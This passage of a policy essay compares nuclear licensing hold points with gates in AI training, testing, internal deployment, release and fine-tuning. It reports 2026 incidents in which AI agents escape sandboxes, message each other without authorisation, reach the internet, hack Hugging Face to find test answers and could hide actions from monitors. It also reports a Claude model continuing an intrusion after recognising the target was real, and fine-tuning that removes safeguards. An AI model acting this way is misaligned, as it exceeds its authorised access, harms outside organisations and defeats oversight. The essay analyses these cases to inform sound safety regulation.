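LC30 requires the licensee to shut a plant down for scheduled maintenance that is impossible while it is running. ONR can specify that the plant may not restart without ONR's consent, which turns a routine shutdown into a hold point that recurs throughout the plant's life. Each time, the regulator gets fresh evidence of the plant's actual condition, whereas a commissioning test could only support a forecast. LC30 works only if the plant can stop and its owner can bear the lost income. Because the consent applies to the restart, it does less to control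 the risks of the shutdown itself.

LC22 controls modifications and experiments. The licensee must classify each one by its importance to safety and justify it in writing. ONR can impose hold points between stages, as it can in commissioning, and can order the licensee to halt. Modifications include changes to equipment, processes and safety cases, so a new argument for running with cracked graphite counts as one. An experiment is any test or non-routine activity outside commissioning and scheduled maintenance, which would include the turbine test at Chernobyl and probably the heating of the graphite at Windscale.

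Much depends on the licensee's initial classification. The staff at Chernobyl regarded their test as mainly an electrical matter and did not consult the reactor's designers properly. Under LC22, a licensee who made a similar mistake could put a dangerous experiment in a low category, and the regulator might never see it. The condition also assumes that nobody can alter the plant without the licensee's knowledge.

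LC15 requires the licensee to review and reassess its safety cases periodically and systematically. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the licensee in practice does a comprehensive review every 10 years. This condition best fits Fukushima, where knowledge changed more than the plant did. In a review, the licensee can compare an old design with current standards and new evidence, even if every component still works as it did on the first day. Ten years is a long time to wait to learn of a problem, but ONR can direct the licensee to review a particular matter sooner. A review makes a difference only if the licensee knows how the plant differs from its original design and somebody can insist on improvements or closure.

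All four conditions place their duties on a single licensee at a licensed site. ONR therefore knows who is responsible for each reactor and where to send its inspectors, and the UK has few enough operating power reactors for ONR to follow each one. Operators can stop a chain reaction in seconds, and under a separate condition, LC31, ONR can direct the licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site. The licensee may not restart it without ONR's consent.

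## Where AI risk rises in steps: training, internal use and release

AI developers have no licensed sites, but they take some steps that a regulator could name in advance. They start large training runs, let models act on real computers, and release them to the public. Each step can raise the risk, and the incidents of 2026 show that a model can do harm well before release, or without ever being released.

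### The start of a large training run

A large training run is the part of AI development most like a nuclear project. Belfield points out that a company plans and checks such a run long in advance, then commits a large share of its computing power to it for months. When he wrote in 2024, only a few companies could manage one, and only once or twice a year. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. He thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. That would require a data centre drawing about five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, and such a data centre would be hard to build secretly.

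The start of a training run meets several of the conditions for a good hold point. The weights are still random, so refusing permission to start leaves nobody exposed to a dangerous model. One company chooses the date and decides whether to start, perhaps making that decision with the owner of the data centre.

Pausing later is also easier for an AI developer than for a reactor operator, because a reactor keeps producing decay heat after it shuts down. A half-trained model does nothing until somebody runs it, so the main danger is theft. Smith warns that a rival country could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre. In 2024, according to Belfield, no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop organised criminals and disloyal insiders.

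Belfield's argument depends on progress continuing to come largely from more computing power. He says the argument would be much weaker if developers found far better algorithms or learned to spread training across many sites.

It is also hard to decide which training runs to count. Developers now give models much of their ability through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the company began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it never intended to release. A rule that covered only the first, largest stage of training could miss runs like these.

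A regulator at this gate also has to judge a model that does not exist yet. How well the regulator can do so depends partly on whether abilities appear predictably as models grow, which researchers have debated since 2022.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 trained with fewer than about 2 × 10^22 computing operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level.

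If dangerous capabilities arise in this way, a gate before training is valuable, but the decision there must rest on poor evidence. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose that a correct answer consists of n tokens (words or pieces of words), and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is:

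P = pⁿ

The table shows an invented example with 10 tokens, in which each tenfold increase in computing power halves the chance of an error.

| Training compute (relative) | Chance of error per token | Average wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 8 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 40% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 2 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.5 | 60% |

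The model improves at the same rate from each row to the next, and a researcher who counts wrong tokens can see this. If she counts only perfect answers, she sees almost nothing in the first two rows and then a sudden ability. Schaeffer and his co-authors found this pattern when they re-marked GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two all-or-nothing measures.

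This explains a good deal, but it is less reassuring for safety than it may sound, because sometimes the all-or-nothing measure is the one that matters. An attacker who needs ten steps to break into a computer may gain nothing from getting nine right, so a model's usefulness to that attacker can jump even when its underlying skill grows smoothly.

Smooth growth helps with forecasting. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, but it also says that some abilities remained hard to predict.

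Later work partly supports both sides. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the measure gave partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models further on a task. In some cases, they could use the results to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

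Fourfold is useful but modest compared with the 10,000-fold gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. A regulator could reasonably ask for a forecast before a training run, with a generous margin for error, but could not rely on it as it would on an engineer's calculation of how much caesium a reactor core will hold. Somebody would have to check the model as it trained, which is why Smith's proposal includes regular tests throughout training.

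### Whether the hazard grows during a run

In pre-training, a model only predicts text. It could be dangerous if somebody took it out of training and used it, but the training itself gives it no way to act. This is a little like a reactor that has been loaded with fuel but has not started a chain reaction.

Reinforcement learning is different because the developer has the model attempt tasks repeatedly, often with tools. The model might write and run programs inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. A model working this way is called an agent, and it can do harm during training if the sandbox fails.

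OpenAI's research models got out of their sandboxes during training. On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run left a message for other agents, although the developers had not set them up to communicate. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without permission. One of the research models from this period later drove an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

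OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to that model. As the run went on, agents more often communicated without authorisation and probed the limits of their environment. Training then reinforced the probing, which may have made the finished model more likely to do the same. The evidence covers only one run, and OpenAI collected it with monitors it had improved in hindsight to look for this behaviour. Still, it suggests that the hazard was already growing during the run.

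A regulator can divide a rising hazard into steps, as it does with reactor power, and OpenAI did something roughly similar in August. The company says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models and studied how they behaved.

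OpenAI also tightened its monitoring. It now required monitoring for every reinforcement learning run and test that involved tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most capable models at the time. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activities it covered.

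These measures did not prevent another incident on 20 September. A research model in training, which should have had no access to the live internet, found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The questions were fairly harmless, but the incident matters because OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the internet.

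The run also failed to stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If this was one of the most serious alerts, that was much slower than the August standard. OpenAI abandoned the training of that model, although it said the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

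OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting.

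This pause was sensible and worked much like a hold point, except that OpenAI decided both when to stop and when it had done enough. Two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A nuclear regulator would normally want evidence of such fixes before agreeing to a restart.

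### Harm during testing

The intrusion into Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capability, so it ran them without the safeguards used in public versions. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

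According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have rewritten its private code. The company found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

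The main facts are undisputed, but some details are provisional. METR (2026) had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

OpenAI had missed at least one earlier chance to stop. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system, and the security team closed some weaknesses and rebuilt the system. But the leaders who handled that response did not understand what the agents had been doing, so the company restarted the tests. Within days the agents had found new ways out. A rule requiring consent to restart, like the one ONR can impose after a reactor's scheduled maintenance, might have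 forced the two groups to share what they knew.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

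The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the test machines had internet access. The instructions told Claude that everything was simulated. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is plausible but fits some cases better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. A newer research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion.

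The release status of the models varied:

| Incident | Model | Release status |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's internal research model | Never intended for release; OpenAI has deactivated it |
| Hugging Face, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparently already released, since OpenAI contrasts it with a "pre-release" model |
| Three organisations, from April | Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's account does not show whether the incidents came before or after release |
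| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic's research test model | Internal |
| Training run, 20 September | OpenAI's research model | Still in training, which OpenAI has abandoned |

None of these incidents resulted from public access. A check at release would have come too late for the research models, and would probably never have applied to the one that OpenAI did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently already been released, but a decision to release it with safeguards gives a regulator little information about tests in which the developer removes them.

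In this respect, testing is like a reactor shutdown with the containment open. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened. A capable model may therefore be more dangerous per hour of use in some tests than in public use, even if many more users make the total risk greater after release. This is only a reasonable guess, because nobody has measured it for AI as the NRC has for one nuclear plant.

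The incidents are fairly good evidence for requiring approval before the first tests that give a capable model tools and remove its safeguards. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped, and a nuclear inspector expects this kind of check before active commissioning. Since a regulator couldn't approve 141,006 runs one at a time, it could approve the test environment and require new approval when the developer changes the environment or brings in a much more capable model.

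Companies run these tests to find out what a model can do, so a long wait for permission would leave them knowing less about models they already have. Permission should therefore depend on whether the environment can contain a model that turns out to be more capable than expected. It should not require advance proof that the model is safe, since the tests are supposed to supply that evidence.

Similar incidents may not be rare. In July, OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials on outside services in a small number of other cases, none as serious as the Hugging Face incident. The Straits Times reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. That total does not measure how much harm the activity caused.

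### Internal deployment

Testing is bounded, at least in principle, but when a company starts using a model for its own work, the model may run for long periods with access to real code and sensitive systems. OpenAI put internal deployment among its highest-risk activities for this reason, along with frontier reinforcement learning.

In 2026 OpenAI described a new model that could work towards an objective for a long time. Its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Persistence is part of what makes such a model useful, so a developer can't simply train it away.

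Internal deployment is harder to date than the start of a training run because testing turns into use gradually. A few engineers may try a model on small tasks, then a whole team may adopt it, and later someone may let it work overnight without supervision. But the company has to grant each new level of access, and a regulator could attach hold points to those decisions, much as nuclear regulators do for increases in reactor power. The obvious candidates are the model's first use with tools, its first access to sensitive systems, and its first permission to act unsupervised.

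OpenAI has tied one of its controls to a model's capability instead. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. From then on, it required monitoring whenever anyone in the company used Astra with tools, not just during training and tests. Much of the other work with Astra remained paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. A rule based on capability is closer to the source of the hazard than one based on dates, but it depends on the company measuring the ability in time and reporting it honestly.

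### Controlled release and open weights

Release raises the risk because far more people can use the model, and some of them want to do harm. How reversible a release is depends on how the developer makes the model available.

Under controlled access, the developer can watch for misuse, block certain requests, exclude particular users and reverse its decisions about access. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Access can also end after release, as it did when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended.

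This makes controlled release easier to reverse than first criticality, which leaves a reactor permanently radioactive. But a developer that withdraws a model cannot undo a cyberattack or take back instructions that a user has already saved.

Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model had not reliably stayed within what its instructions authorised during internal tests. OpenAI had said it would slow or stop developing or deploying systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and here it gave up a planned commercial release. The case shows that a gate at release can work. OpenAI had planned the release, controlled it completely and tested the model beforehand, and it acted on the results.

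But nobody outside OpenAI could make that decision or stop the company from reversing it. The model also still existed, with all its abilities, after OpenAI refused to release it. A finished model already contains most of its hazard, unlike a reactor that has never gone critical, so the public's safety depends on what the company does with the model internally. This is especially concerning when the company refuses release because the model exceeds its authority.

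Mistakes are much harder to correct once a model's weights are open. The developer can't see what people do with the copies they download, and users can remove the safeguards by altering the weights. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated its research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It could not have contained the model this way if thousands of people had already had copies.

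Publishing weights is therefore the step in AI development closest to an irreversible step in a nuclear project, and the one where a hold point makes the most sense. In one way it is worse, because the developer can't shut down copies of the model that other people run. A nuclear operator can't undo first criticality but can still shut the reactor down.

Publishing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already freely available. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. If so, refusing one release would do little more than delay access to those abilities, though even a few months could help defenders repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

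Open weights also have benefits, as the July incident showed. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, it found that the guardrails on commercial models could not distinguish investigators from attackers. It instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued afterwards for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's business depends on sharing models, but its investigators did need a model they controlled.

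A developer that wants these benefits can still release a model in stages, starting with a small group of testers, then moving to controlled public access, and publishing the weights only when experience supports it. That step comes last because it cannot be undone. Theft can also put the weights beyond the developer's control before then, which is a reason to require strong security before training begins.

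## Fine-tuning after release

Anyone who has downloaded a finished model's weights can train it further. Researchers call this fine-tuning when it uses far fewer examples than the original training did. It adjusts the weights so that the model's answers become more like the examples. Most people do it for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to a company's own documents. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, change its behaviour in unintended ways, or make it better at something dangerous, and this can happen after the model has passed its last gate.

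### What it costs and who can do it

Fine-tuning takes little computation because the original developer has already done most of the training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, from scratch on 550 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on 305 million. A model needs about the same computation per token in both cases, so fine-tuning took roughly 1/1,800 of the original computation, or about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Larger models need more computation to fine-tune, but the ratio can be just as low. Training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged can reduce the computation further.

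Anyone who has a model's open weights can fine-tune it on any suitable computer without telling anybody. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models through a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains and runs the model, so the weights never leave the developer's computers.

### Losing the safeguards

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues, among others, found that a small amount of training data could do this, even if the data were harmless.

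The problem persists in newer models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of model and method, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They graded the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. Every model's highest score was above 0.74, including those of five models that researchers had specially trained to resist tampering. A high score shows that a model will try to help with something harmful, but the help might not work.

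O'Brien and colleagues took models with a safeguard that suppressed knowledge related to biological weapons and trained them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The safeguard quickly stopped working, even though the text had nothing to do with biological threats.

A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without knowing it. A nuclear licensee might misjudge how much a modification matters to safety, but the company may not realise that fine-tuning can affect safety at all.

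### Broad changes from narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. They named this effect emergent misalignment. A copy trained on secure code did not show it.

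The best-known figure from that work, 20% of answers misaligned, probably overstates how common the effect was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the figure came from eight questions, which Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o, but less reliably in other models. When they trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Size is not the only factor, however. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that misaligned answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0% to about 41% after training on risky financial data. The two studies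 measured misalignment differently, but the choice of training data probably matters a great deal.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Inside GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters in its training text. Strengthening this pattern in the normal model made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and that bad examples in a narrow area lead it to imitate an unpleasant one. Other researchers have proposed different explanations, and Domingues and colleagues consider the question open.

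A few errors in a training set may not be enough to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data and saw misalignment once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. They warn against treating these figures as safe limits.

People may also be able to prevent or reverse the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the task before it became misaligned. In five of the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, they could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the improvement on the task. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from one model with 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such repairs. In its experiments, a similarly quick recovery depended largely on differences in answer length.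 Once the researchers corrected for this, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

Domingues and colleagues also question the usual measurements. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and abusive language. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways, so a single score leaves out a lot. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because they trained each model only once on each dataset.

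A developer cannot test thoroughly for emergent misalignment at release because the effect depends on fine-tuning data that someone else will choose later. Whoever fine-tunes the model has a better chance of finding it, but only if they test the model on more than the task it has just learned. Someone who trains a model to give financial advice, for example, has little reason to test how it answers questions about violence.

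### OpenAI's worst-case test

When a model loses its safeguards, people can use dangerous abilities that it already has. Fine-tuning might also add new ones. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how much fine-tuning could add.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI staff tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, specialised data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its skills in biology and hacking.

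OpenAI compared the results with its High capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that threshold, so o3 served as a reference point.

Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

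The model barely improved at hacking. Without hints, it could not complete any of the exercises that required attacking a simulated network. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. Other open models already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI therefore judged that publishing the weights would add little risk.

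OpenAI's fine-tuning test is the best example so far of assessing a later risk at an earlier gate. The company was worried about fine-tuning that other people would do after release, on their own computers, where it could not control them. Doing the fine-tuning first gave it evidence while it could still decide not to publish the model. Such tests appear to be rare. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release.

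OpenAI could report only the highest capability its own staff had achieved by the summer of 2025, whereas nuclear engineers can calculate the most radioactive core a reactor will ever hold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools and supporting software. They also say that further pre-training might have increased the model's capability, for example if an attacker restored the hazardous data that OpenAI had filtered out.

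The test also could not cover methods not yet invented, data not yet collected, or the extra computing power that $1 million will buy in a few years. The hacking result looks especially likely to become outdated, because the model failed mainly through a general weakness at long tasks, which developers everywhere are trying to fix.

The margin that Buhl and colleagues would allow for later gains has limited use for models with open weights. If the gains exceeded it, a new safety case might show that the release had been a mistake, but the developer could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

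OpenAI's comparison with other open models can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, each release may look harmless while together they take open models past the High level. Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and say that developers should consider the absolute risk as well as the increase from each release.

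A regulator could still require a test of this kind before any capable model's weights are published, but it would need to specify what sort of attacker the developer must imitate. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. OpenAI's $1 million attacker is an early version of that idea. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that developers can anticipate everything that others will do with a model, so the test's result would be an estimate that eventually goes out of date.

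### Building resistance into the weights

Another approach is to make a model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Many researchers have tried this after pre-training, by training the model to suppress dangerous knowledge or to keep refusing under attack. Casper and colleagues say that inventors of such defences often report that their defences survive thousands of training steps (small updates to the weights). When other researchers test the defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps.

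O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models from the start. They searched the training data for terms connected with biological threats and, in their strictest version, removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. A less strict version used a second filter to keep some of the harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

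The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology text, over ten times as many as the earlier defences had. They also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after training on ordinary Wikipedia text. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, so the results are only indirect evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

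The filtered models could still use dangerous information, and answered questions well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence that suppressed such answers helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

Ten thousand steps may also be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Running two chips for 17 hours would cost about $100, assuming $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend at least 10,000 times as much. Casper and colleagues wonder whether even this much resistance would seriously hinder misuse. However, an attacker might find good training data harder to obtain than computing power.

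Filtering has not worked as well elsewhere. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology-related data sets used for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. The remaining data may have been enough for the model to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or tendencies such as rudeness. They consider it an open question whether filtering would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

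*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured may be largely an artefact of the form in which they released the weights. If so, a regulator should not accept filtering as a substitute for a worst-case test. Filtering may still be worth doing as an extra obstacle, since it takes little extra compute and seems to do little harm to the model's other abilities.

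### Who makes the change

A nuclear licensee makes its own modifications, and LC22 requires it to justify them beforehand. How much fine-tuning differs from this depends mostly on who holds the weights.

| | Modification to a reactor | Fine-tuning through a developer's service | Fine-tuning of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | The licensee or its contractors | The developer, at a customer's request | Anyone with a copy |
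| Who knows about it | The licensee, and the regulator if the change matters enough | The developer and the customer | Possibly nobody else |
| Checks before use | A written safety justification, sometimes with a hold point | The developer can inspect the data and test the new model | Only those that the person chooses to make |
| If it proves dangerous | The licensee can shut the plant down | The developer can withdraw the model | Nobody can reliably recall the copies |

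With open weights, a regulator may not even know whom to ask for a justification. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. One person may modify a model and pass it to another, who modifies it again in a different country. People have already fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

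Fine-tuning through a developer's service is much closer to the nuclear case, because the developer knows who the customer is, carries out the fine-tuning itself and can refuse to run the resulting model. Hossain and colleagues note that some defences are practical only in this setting, because someone has to be able to apply them during or after fine-tuning.

A customer can still disguise harmful training data so that it passes the developer's filters, and Wang and colleagues warn that innocent-looking errors in the data could cause emergent misalignment. The developer should therefore test the fine-tuned model as well as the data. It could hardly ask a regulator to approve every fine-tuning job, but it could sort the jobs by risk and refer only the most serious ones.

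Customers have a related problem: when the developer updates a model they build on, their earlier tests may no longer apply. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that a conventional safety case largely holds until the next design change. A company that builds on somebody else's model may not control when that change happens, or even hear about it.

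A tuning service could also help a developer decide whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss offering one as an intermediate stage, with few restrictions on the data, so that the developer can see what people try to do with the model. This would give the developer evidence from many real users, whereas OpenAI's test relied on its own staff's ingenuity.

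## Scaffolds, tools and run-time computation

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but people can also improve a model's performance without changing them, by running it for longer, building better software around it, or connecting it to new tools and data. These changes often cost little, and they produce no new model for a regulator to examine.

### Three kinds of gain

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI sort these improvements into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

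Inference means running a trained model, so inference gain comes from using more computation at run time. A model can use it to produce one long chain of reasoning, or to make many separate attempts from which it or another program picks the best. Extra computation did little for earlier models. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce models that benefit much more from it.

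Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as careful prompts, tools, or a scaffold that divides a task among several copies of the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of this kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Goemans and colleagues also count narrow fine-tuning as a systems gain, although it changes the weights. They think that most systems built on frontier models add nothing that matters for safety, but that a few let the model do things it couldn't do before.

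Asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers lack, such as classified data on software flaws, specialised hardware or a government's knowledge of weapons. Only a few organisations hold such assets, and the developer usually cannot test for this gain because the assets are secret.

Scaffolds, tools and run-time computation are often used together. A hacking agent might need a good scaffold to recognise weaknesses in software, and a lot of run-time computation to search many systems and try many attacks.

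### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It measures how much more training a model would have needed to improve by the same amount:

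CEG = C′ / C

- C is the computing power used to train the model.
- C′ is the computing power needed to train a model of the same family that does equally well without the enhancement.

One of their examples uses PaLM, a family of Google models. Researchers showed the models a few worked solutions to get them to reason step by step before answering. On two sets of school maths problems, this improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model would have.

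Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Google trained both versions on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.9 × 10^23 operations for the smaller model and 2.5 × 10^24 for the larger. The ratio between them is a CEG of about 9. The prompts required no training, but they made the answers up to ten times longer, so each answer took up to ten times the computation.

Davidson and colleagues say this estimate is too high because Google had trained the larger model on too little text for its size. With the same computing power, Google could have produced a better model, which would have been harder to match. When the researchers repeated the exercise with data from newer models, they found smaller gains.

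They made similar estimates for other enhancements, some of which also needed a little fine-tuning:

| Enhancement | Type of test | CEG | Run-time computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | School maths | About 9 | Up to 10 times as much |
| A calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, maths and dates | Over 20 | No increase |
| The same set of tools | Translation | 1 (no gain) | No increase |
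| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | School maths | Over 26 | 200 times as much |
| An agent that tests and revises its own code | Programming | Over 10 | About 80 times as much |
| 1,000 times as many attempts | Programming | Over 100 | 1,000 times as much |

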